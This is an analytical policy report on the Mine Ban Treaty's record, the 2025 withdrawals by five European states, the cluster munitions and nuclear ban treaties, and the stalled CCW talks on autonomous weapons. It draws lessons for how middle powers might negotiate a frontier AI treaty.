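Members have done best at destroying their stockpiles. By governments' own declarations, 94 countries have finished, destroying more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the treaty's 162 members have no stockpile left. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still have mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that Greece began sending its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the transfers paused the next year.

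Some members keep many more mines for training than the one or two thousand that delegations in Oslo had in mind. Finland and Bangladesh each kept more than 12,000, and 21 other members kept more than 1,000.

Clearing land has gone much more slowly. Thirty-two members have cleared every mined area they knew of, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026. In 2014 the members set a goal of finishing everywhere by 2025, but only five more countries had finished by late that year. Of the 32 that still had a deadline to meet, 26 had been clearing land for 20 years or more. These countries have had their ten-year limit extended repeatedly, and 13 of them asked for another extension between January and October 2025.

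The area that members declare safe each year can overstate how much land they clear. In 2024 they declared 1,115 square kilometres safe, but for 80 per cent of that, surveyors concluded that there were no mines without physically searching the land. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, counts only land that deminers cleared. It reports 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025.

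Members' armies have mostly stopped laying mines. Ukraine is the clear exception, and Cambodia may be another. A mine expert who had worked there told Reuters that the mines on the Thai border had been in the ground for a few months at most, though Cambodia says they are left over from old wars.

### Casualties

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. The toll had fallen from 7,093 in 2020 to about 5,500 in 2021 and about 4,700 in 2022 before it began to rise, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). The 2025 toll is above the average for the treaty's lifetime. The Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024, or roughly 6,400 a year (Common Dreams, 2025). The fall since the 1990s is probably larger than these records show, because researchers missed thousands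 of casualties in the early years.

The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the latest increase to newly laid mines, particularly in Myanmar, and to refugees returning to Syria. Only the second explanation fits the casualty figures. Myanmar's toll fell from 2,029 to 1,891, though it was still the highest in the world. Syria's rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602, while the world total rose by 650. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the 2026 edition, called Syria "a post-war crisis" in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

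Human Rights Watch reports that children made up half of the civilian casualties whose age researchers knew. That comes to 1,690 children, or about a quarter of all recorded casualties. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) states more broadly that half of all those affected were children.

Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half of all recorded casualties in 2025. Both countries have had long civil wars, so this does not prove that membership protects people. The total also includes casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired or dropped, which the treaty does not cover. In 2024 factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties, three times as many as in 2020. Improvised mines caused 2,077. Armed groups make and lay most improvised mines, and in 2024–25 they were using mines in ten member states. The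 treaty covers improvised mines, but its members can prosecute the people who lay them only if they can catch those people.

### Did the stigma reach countries outside the treaty?

Campaigners hoped that the ban would shame countries that never signed it, but Myanmar and Russia have still used mines. Myanmar's army has laid them every year since the Monitor began in 1999. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia has used mines extensively since 2014, and the 2025 Monitor counted at least 13 types that Russian forces had used in Ukraine since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Markings on some of them showed that Russia had made mines as recently as 2021. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an article from a small news site, claims that the ban did shame the countries outside it, and that "even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines" for years.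 That claim does not fit Myanmar or Russia.

It fits the United States much better. American forces have not laid anti-personnel mines on any scale since the 1991 Gulf War, despite long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the country stopped exporting the mines in 1992. But both kinds of restraint began before the treaty existed, though the treaty may have prolonged them.

American policy on mines has changed under almost every president since 1997. Bill Clinton planned to find replacements for mines by 2006. In 2004 George W. Bush dropped the goal of joining the treaty, though he also decided to phase out mines that do not self-destruct. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. Biden also promised that the United States would not export mines or, outside Korea, help anyone do what the treaty forbids.

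In November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it was sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty, and in December it announced a second transfer. The transfers contradicted the policy Biden had adopted two years earlier. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the Trump administration removed the limits altogether in 2025. It also quotes the Monitor's finding that American forces may have used the Gator system to scatter anti-vehicle mines near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. Gator is one of the mixed systems the United States tried to protect in Oslo, but the evidence from Iran concerns only its anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows.

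The treaty gave US presidents who wanted to restrict mines a standard to move towards. It did not stop their successors from dropping the restrictions, or Biden from sending mines to an ally at war that asked for them.

Production offers better evidence of restraint. The first Monitor found that 54 countries had made anti-personnel mines. The 2025 edition listed 12 non-members as producers, but only four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be making or developing mines. The other eight, including China and Pakistan, were listed because they had not promised never to make them. By 2026 the list had grown to 15, and Poland was among the active producers. The 2025 edition's section on transfers names only two suppliers, the United States and Iran, which had advertised mines for export.

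The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the treaty, and the number of states in favour has grown from 142 in 1997 to 173 in December 2024, when Russia voted against and 14 states abstained. Twelve of the 14, including the United States, India and both Koreas, have abstained consistently since 1997, so the countries that mattered most have hardly changed their positions. Egypt and Iran still complain that governments negotiated the treaty outside the UN. Voting in favour also requires little of a state. Singapore supports the resolution while defending its right to keep mines, and the five countries that have since left the treaty all voted for the resolution.

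### The treaty or declining need?

Supporters give the treaty most of the credit. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, says that it has reduced civilian casualties and that a global consensus had made mines "a symbol of inhumanity". Critics such as Beier and Crosby proposed instead, soon after the signing, that armies had given up a weapon they no longer valued.

In January 2024, Latvia's commander, Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, argued against mines on military grounds. He told Latvian television that other weapons could achieve the same effect or a stronger one. He also said that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that soldiers would have to watch a minefield day and night.

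Declining need cannot explain everything, because an army that no longer wants its mines can leave them in a warehouse, which costs less than destroying them. Members destroyed 55 million mines because the treaty required them to do so within four years. But a government that thought mines essential would probably not have joined, so the members' good record partly reflects which governments chose to join.

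The treaty also helped to reduce the need for mines, because armies that could not use them found substitutes. The Finnish Defence Forces said in 2022 that they had adapted their operations to existing agreements and were looking into other ways to fill the gap. Kalniņš said that Latvia had worked towards more modern weapons for years. The substitutes make it hard to say how much of the change came from the law, but this suggests that a ban can weaken the military argument against it if it lasts long enough.

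### Five governments leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that the threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". On 1 April Finland's prime minister announced that Finland would also prepare to leave. He said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be ready for changes in its security.

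The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each left six months later. No country had left the treaty before. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls these five withdrawals the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Before them, every EU country and every NATO country except the United States was a member. Now 22 of the 27 EU countries and 26 of the 32 NATO countries are.

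In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, Estonia's commander, Major General Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that an assessment carried out with experts had found the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Finland's government reviewed the question but did not publish the result. As late as October 2024, Finland had joined the other Nordic countries in urging every state to sign up to the treaty without delay.

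Campaigners doubt that the mines will help. Tamar Gabelnick, the ICBL's director, told journalists that the governments wanted to show their voters they were doing something, and asked how mines could protect anyone from drones. *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* (2026), an article on the Polish defence news site Portal Obronny, quotes Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International as saying that nobody had presented data showing that anti-personnel mines stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. It adds that military experts credit several belts of different defences.

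These critics have campaigned against mines for years, and Ukraine's behaviour is evidence against their view. No European army has more recent experience of fighting Russia, and during the war Ukraine asked for anti-personnel mines and started making its own. The commanders' advice is also compatible with the ministers' decision. Merilo said there was "currently no need" to withdraw, while the ministers wanted to keep the option of using mines in a future war. They seem to have valued that option more than staying in the treaty.

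Leaving also had few consequences for the five governments. At least 22 of the 166 members publicly expressed concern, but the ICBL called the reaction of other members and institutions "relatively muted". More than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against the withdrawals, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement about the renewed danger from mines, but none of the five reversed its decision.

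Poland is moving to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, more than a quarter as many as the treaty's members have destroyed since the 1990s. Production could start at the end of 2026, and officials have said Poland might export mines to allies. Finland plans to make a million mines, starting in 2028. Lithuania is discussing production with Poland and Ukraine.

But a dangerous neighbour does not always lead a government to leave the treaty. Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in and joined those who expressed concern. Lebanon joined the treaty during a conflict of its own.

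### Why Ukraine could not leave

A member may leave the Mine Ban Treaty for any reason if it explains its decision to the other members and the UN Security Council. Its withdrawal takes effect after six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice period ends.

That condition comes from the laws of war. The 1949 Geneva Conventions and the CCW also hold a state to its obligations until a conflict ends. In Oslo the United States asked for a right to leave in a national emergency, and the other governments refused. Armies mostly lay mines during wars, so a ban that a country could drop when a war started would have protected very few people.

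But the rule encourages a threatened country to leave early. If Russia had invaded Estonia in November 2025, Estonia's notice period would not yet have ended, and it would have had to fight the whole war under the ban. A government that thinks it may need mines therefore has to decide in peacetime, without knowing whether it will be attacked.

Ukraine had no such choice by 2025. On 18 July it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. In the note attached to its draft law, Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw from or suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". It argued that it had joined the treaty relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States undertook not to use force against it.

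Human Rights Watch and the ICBL reject this argument. They conclude that the treaty cannot allow suspension, because it forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and does not let members withdraw during a war. They add that a weapons ban is meant to apply in war, so an invasion is not a change that releases a member. They also say that Article 62 does not apply during armed conflict, citing Article 73 of the same convention. Article 73 provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, so it weakens Ukraine's argument but does not by itself make suspension illegal. The wording of the Mine Ban Treaty is the stronger objection, and it is hard to see how Ukraine could overcome it. Human Rights Watch reported that several governments had sent objections to the UN by December 2025.

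The dispute changed little on the battlefield. Ukraine had accepted American mines eight months before it announced the suspension, and the 2026 Monitor reports that it now uses 3D-printed and drone-dropped mines. Ukraine is fighting Russia, which has never accepted the ban, and the treaty makes no exception for that. Ukraine is still legally a member, must report to the other members every year, and has said that the suspension will end with the war. Poland has left the treaty, so it has no such duties and would have to join again.

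### What the exits suggest for AI

Five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty over a weapon that some of their own commanders had just said they could do without. Many governments expect frontier AI to determine which countries are rich and which are safe, so a frightened government would probably leave an AI treaty more readily than a mine ban.

An AI treaty among middle powers might look stable for years before members began to leave. Most of them would lose little by joining, just as Finland lost little while it had other weapons and a peaceful border. The treaty would come under strain when a member felt threatened by something that only a stronger model seemed able to counter, such as a hostile state's automated cyberattacks. The countries closest to the danger would leave first, and their neighbours might well leave with them, as the Baltic states did.

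It would also be harder to restrain the United States and China on AI through stigma. For three decades American commanders rarely wanted to lay mines, so they gave up almost nothing by not using them. American and Chinese companies compete on frontier AI, and both countries' armed forces want it too. Russia's use of mines in Ukraine is probably a better guide to how a great power outside an AI treaty would behave.

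An AI treaty's withdrawal clause would need more thought than the Mine Ban Treaty's got in 1997. Six months' notice gave the other members time to object, but if the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would almost triple in that time. A rule against leaving in wartime would not help much, because the emergency would more likely be a rival's progress than an invasion. Drafters could forbid members to leave during that kind of emergency too, but Ukraine's example suggests that a badly frightened government would break the treaty instead. The stricter rule still has some merit, because a country in breach remains bound by its obligations and the other members can keep pressing it to meet them.

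Obligations that take a long time to reverse hold up better than simple promises. Finland cannot replace its mine stockpile quickly and does not expect to start production until two years after leaving the treaty. An AI treaty could create a similar delay by limiting how many advanced chips and large data centres members may have, so that a country that left would have to buy and build more before it could start a large training run. If a member kept its data centres and only promised not to start large training runs, it could start one on the day its notice period ended. A treaty could not create this delay for algorithms or copied models.

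Members of an AI treaty could also agree in advance on the consequences of leaving. The Mine Ban Treaty has no penalty for leaving, and the five governments that decided to leave mainly faced criticism. If an AI treaty restricted exports to outsiders, a member that left would face those restrictions at once. A similar rule in the Mine Ban Treaty might have made Finland's parliament hesitate in 2025, but it might also have kept Finland from joining in the first place.

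## Has the method worked for other weapons, including autonomous ones?

Campaigners and sympathetic governments have copied the Ottawa Process twice, for cluster munitions in 2007–08 and for nuclear weapons in 2017, and got a treaty each time. They have talked of doing the same for autonomous weapons since at least 2021, but no government has yet started such a process.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions. Many fail to explode on landing and lie in the fields like mines. The UN estimated that Israel fired up to four million submunitions into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, most of them in the last three days of the war. That November, the CCW's review conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty on the weapon. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr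 Støre, immediately invited willing governments to Oslo.

The Oslo Process on cluster munitions followed the Canadian model closely. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments that came to Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Norway steered the work with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru, and further meetings took place in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Only governments that had endorsed a declaration in Wellington could vote at the final conference in Dublin, where a two-thirds majority could make decisions. The 107 participants adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions without a vote on 30 May 2008, 15 months after the first meeting. Ninety-four states signed it that December, and it entered into force in August 2010.

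The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and Brazil stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States did not attend the talks, so the argument over Korea did not recur, but its allies won concessions that the mine negotiators would probably have refused. Members may take part in joint operations with countries that still use cluster munitions. The treaty's definition of a cluster munition also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, finds its own target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. This allowed Germany to keep an anti-tank shell that met these conditions.

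Other exemptions failed because campaigners had evidence against them. Britain wanted to keep a shell whose submunitions were designed to destroy themselves, and tests had suggested that about 1 per cent would fail. Researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid examined strikes in Lebanon and found a failure rate of around 10 per cent. Two days before the conference adopted the text, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions.

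The convention led its members to destroy all their declared stocks by the end of 2023, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. However, a 2004 Pentagon report to Congress listed about 728 million submunitions in American stocks alone, four times as many.

The record of states outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions looks much like the record on mines. The United States hardly used cluster munitions after invading Iraq in 2003. In 2008 it promised to stop using the least reliable ones by 2018, but it dropped that deadline in 2017 and began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Russia has used them in Ukraine since the start of its full-scale invasion.

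Leaving the CCW also had a drawback that the mine campaign largely avoided. In 2011 the United States and other large owners backed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, including leading members of the new convention, opposed it because it would have given legal cover to newer weapons they had just banned. The protocol failed. Those states protected a clear rule but turned down a partial limit on countries that were never going to accept a full ban.

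Lithuania was the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, citing the threat from Russia, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Twelve days later, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined the cluster munitions convention, so Lithuania had given up a weapon that these allies were free to buy.

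### Nuclear weapons

Dozens of armies owned mines and cluster munitions, but only nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons therefore tests what the method can do when nearly all the signatories have nothing to give up.

The governments that wanted to ban nuclear weapons, including Austria, Mexico, Ireland, Brazil and South Africa, borrowed the humanitarian framing of the landmine campaign. Three conferences in 2013 and 2014 examined what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and whether doctors and aid agencies could help the survivors. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which modelled itself on the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), organised public support. These governments gave up on the Conference on Disarmament but stayed within the UN by turning to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December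 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold negotiations.

Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, chaired the talks in New York. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against it. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty came into force in January 2021. It now has more than 70 members, but none has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

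The nuclear-armed states have not moved toward disarmament. SIPRI estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. Most members of the new treaty had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining required little change from them and took no warheads out of service.

The United States nevertheless worked hard against the ban. In October 2016 it urged its NATO allies to vote against negotiations, warning that a treaty could interfere with nuclear cooperation, and in 2020 it asked states that had ratified to withdraw. It evidently feared some effect on its allies, because its nuclear strategy depends on their ports, bases and public opinion. Some investors did react, including the large Dutch pension fund ABP, which announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. Supporters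 argue that stigma takes decades to work, which may be true, but so far the treaty has had no visible effect on any arsenal.

### Autonomous weapons and the expert group

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began in 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now has more than 250 member organisations. It wants a treaty that keeps people in control of decisions to use force. Like the ICBL, it first worked through the CCW. The CCW's parties first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017 and produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019.

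In 2023 the parties gave the experts a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign, quotes this wording in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument could be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so both sides could accept the wording.

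The Netherlands chaired the group and from 2024 revised a "rolling text" between sessions, much as Austria had revised its mine drafts. Austria could send out a new version over a government's objections, but the Dutch chair needed every party's consent to the final report. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported that position.

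Most proposals for a treaty have two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The ICRC favours banning weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people directly. States would limit the others, for example by restricting what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. A drone that hunts for human shapes would be illegal, but a ship could still have a gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision. Armies would keep the systems they rely on most, as they kept anti-tank mines in 1997.

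In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, gave the main reason for the first tier. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and she doubts that a machine can recognise them as a person would. Opponents of new rules reply that the law already forbids weapons that cannot make such distinctions, so the first tier should only restate it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the ban should also cover a weapon that could make these distinctions. Campaigners, who object to machines killing people at all, say it should.

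At the group's last session, in September 2026, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). They removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the amended text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

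The majority also showed its strength in the General Assembly, which passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour. A year later 166 states supported another, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. In 2025 discussions expanded from Geneva to New York (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". By then the United States and Israel were also voting against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

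The Assembly could have called the negotiations itself, as it had for nuclear weapons. Instead, it asked the CCW to call them, which could not act without the consent of the countries that had just voted no.

### What the review conference decided

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the CCW to negotiate a binding protocol in 25 days of meetings in 2027. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) lists the same states. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of talks in each of two years. Stop Killer Robots insisted on one year and said states should reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. WGCU reported that the United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

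The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. A clear majority backed Schialer's two-year plan early in the week.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed as that majority gave way. By Thursday evening somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the planned protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, then a protocol again, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the text still called for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's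 delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and by half past three both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone from the text.

The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

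Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes further than the one from 2023, because the experts must now work on an instrument and not only on its elements. But any party can still block the instrument, its legal force, or its adoption as a protocol. The CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003, on clearing up explosives after a war, and has not restricted a weapon since the laser and mine protocols of 1995 and 1996.

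Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, says Washington and Moscow both got the veto they wanted. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans had looked for a compromise. Both accounts may be right, since a compromise without binding rules would have suited the United States.

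### Why no government has started a separate process

Supporters of a separate process have a strong case on procedure. After twelve years of talks, the CCW has no negotiating mandate. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a forum where 128 parties do not all have to agree. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now act elsewhere. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months, which is how long the cluster munitions convention took.

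Campaigners made similar arguments after the previous review conference failed in December 2021. Amnesty International UK wrote that a separate process might be necessary, and compared the deadlock to those that led to the mine and cluster munition treaties. Fortune (2021) reported a view that the failure might be the best opportunity in years for effective action. Austria and New Zealand called for new international law, and in the five years since, they have kept working through the CCW and the General Assembly.

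States that want to stay in the CCW argue that a treaty on these weapons needs the countries that build them. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are all parties to the CCW. If they stayed outside a ban, they could keep deploying autonomous drones, and members that faced those drones would be at a disadvantage. China is a particular reason to stay, because The Guardian listed it, along with Iran, among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, whereas in 1997 it rejected a mine ban altogether. But in earlier CCW papers China described the systems it would ban narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched, so its support might not restrict any weapon an army wants.

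Supporters could answer that the major powers are already in the CCW and have used their membership to block rules. They could also let other states join later, as the mine negotiators did. The failure of the 2011 protocol on cluster munitions suggests a more serious problem, which is that members of a strict treaty might feel obliged to oppose a weaker CCW protocol that would bind the United States and China. A government would have to judge whether such a protocol is likely, and the November result gives it little reason to think so.

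Another difficulty is knowing how many supporters are committed. Løvold reports that 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty, and that about 100 at the November conference wanted binding rules soon. According to WGCU, at least 50 called for a strict timetable. Only about a dozen backed a one-year deadline, the proposal closest to what Canada demanded in 1996. Some governments in the larger groups presumably support a treaty because they expect Russia to block it. No one will know how many governments would sign a commitment like the Brussels Declaration until someone asks them.

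The positions of Britain, France and Germany matter especially. Antena 3's summary says that all three, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, develop AI weapons and preferred a non-binding agreement. But WGCU lists France and Germany among the supporters of binding rules on a fixed timetable. The two reports may describe different moments of the same week, or governments that wanted rules but would not insist on them. Britain and France changed sides on mines in 1997 after elections and public campaigns. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, commissioned a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported one, according to Løvold, though people can support a treaty in a poll without basing their vote on it.

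Europe is also less safe than it was in 1997. Swissinfo reported on the talks in the context of recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty, and a government that has just decided it may need mines is unlikely to renounce a newer weapon. Ukraine relies on drones and is making them more autonomous. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that the United States promised dominance in autonomous weapons in its 2025 security strategy. Washington has also shown, by imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court, that it will punish an institution created over its objections.

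The governments with the most experience of leaving a forum have been active in this one. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico, four of the seven sponsors of the one-year plan, helped steer the Ottawa Process. So did the Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, and Switzerland, which presided over the November conference. Peru and New Zealand helped lead the Oslo Process. These governments could organise a breakaway conference, but they would have to give up a process they have worked on for years. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the result disappointing and promised to keep working for regulation, the newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports. By late November, neither she nor any other minister appeared to have issued an invitation like Axworthy's.

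Accepting the weak mandate did not prevent the pro-treaty states from negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. Canada accepted the CCW's mine protocol in 1996 and announced its own conference on the same day. Any of the pro-treaty states could also have vetoed the final text in November, as Stop Killer Robots had urged, and ended the CCW talks without a result. That would have made it much easier to argue for leaving. The two-year mandate instead gives every hesitant government a reason to wait until 2028.

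Moving outside the UN does not by itself produce binding rules either. The Netherlands started a series of summits on military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Just Security reports that Kenya will host the next one in April 2027. Russia was not invited, so it could not have obstructed the meetings, but they have produced only voluntary commitments. The organisers wanted a broad discussion of military AI and did not require participants to support a ban first.

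### When such a treaty changes what armies do

A government can get a treaty by this method if it is willing to host the talks and enough others can join without giving up much. The nuclear ban was the easiest of the three treaties to negotiate. It took less than seven months from the General Assembly's vote to the adopted text, about half as long as either of the others, and its signatories gave up the least. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that quick agreement on a treaty is poor evidence that it will do much.

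The Mine Ban Treaty and the cluster munitions convention worked largely because some of the countries that owned the weapons joined. Britain, France and Germany could destroy large stocks of mines and cluster munitions because they had other ways to stop an enemy's tanks. None of the nuclear-armed states thought it had a substitute for its nuclear weapons. Countries outside the treaties, such as the United States, used fewer mines and cluster munitions for a time, mostly while they had little need for them, and then supplied both to Ukraine.

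Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. More than nine countries are developing them, and the technology is getting cheaper, so many states that do not have them yet will be able to buy or build them. A treaty could commit those states before their armies come to depend on the weapons, which is the best argument for acting before 2028. The mine campaign never had that chance, because most armies had owned mines for decades. Accounts conflict on how widely armies already use autonomous weapons. WGCU reports that people still control the AI-assisted drones in Ukraine and Gaza remotely, while activists quoted by the Associated Press say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine.

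But the countries most likely to sign early, such as Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, are not driving development. A treaty founded mostly by such states would probably resemble the nuclear ban, except that it would help keep new buyers out. If Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Turkey also joined, it would bind several of the armies and manufacturers creating the market. A breakaway conference would therefore have to offer those countries terms they could accept, probably through the regulated tier, without exempting the weapons the ban is meant to stop.

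## Who could convene such a process for AI, and on what subject?

In the Ottawa Process, Canada's Lloyd Axworthy set a date for signing a treaty, Austria wrote a draft, several governments hosted meetings, richer states promised to help pay for clearance, and the ICBL campaigned around the world. In late 2026, several governments want to lead on AI, including some that helped steer the process in 1997, but none appears to have set a date for an AI treaty.

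### Canada

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together as great-power rivalry returned. He did not want them to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the superpowers and the companies with the largest data centres. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* treats Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 as part of the same project.

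That month, experts and officials met privately at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss an international report on AI safety. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy adviser there saw little follow-up to the Davos speech. The adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada did not yet have "the right chips" and needed a coalition first. Another speaker, who had just visited California, said that worried employees of the big AI companies wanted middle powers to step in. The same week, at the G7 summit in France, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

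Axworthy could have heard similar advice in 1996, when the Western powers dismissed a "coalition of the angels". But Canada had mines of its own to destroy, whereas it has no frontier AI developer to pause. Axworthy also invited other governments and set a date, so they had to answer him. If Canada called on companies in California to pause, it would not be asking its allies to do anything. The adviser was therefore right about a bare announcement, but a treaty conference might get a better response.

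Carney has proposed a different kind of institution. In September he told Bloomberg that a "technology stability board" along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense, CityNews reports. The Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies. The United States and China both belong to it, members decide by consensus, and its recommendations are not legally binding. A technology board on that model would include both superpowers and give each the kind of veto that Canada left the official forums to escape. When reporters asked AI minister Evan Solomon whether Canada would lead the effort, he said no country was trying to take credit for the idea.

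Canada's policy at home would also limit what it could ask of others. It adopted the June strategy, "AI for All", after failing to pass a comprehensive AI law. Federal departments must assess the effects of their automated decisions and explain them to the people affected, but Just Security points out that the strategy names no clear authority to oversee companies and relies on voluntary compliance. The strategy gave Canada's AI Safety Institute $50 million. The government later invested 32 times as much in Cohere, which gives it a financial stake in a developer whose chief executive distrusts rules written by larger rivals.

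### Norway and Finland

Jonas Gahr Støre, who started the Oslo Process on cluster munitions as Norway's foreign minister, is now its prime minister. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission backed it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

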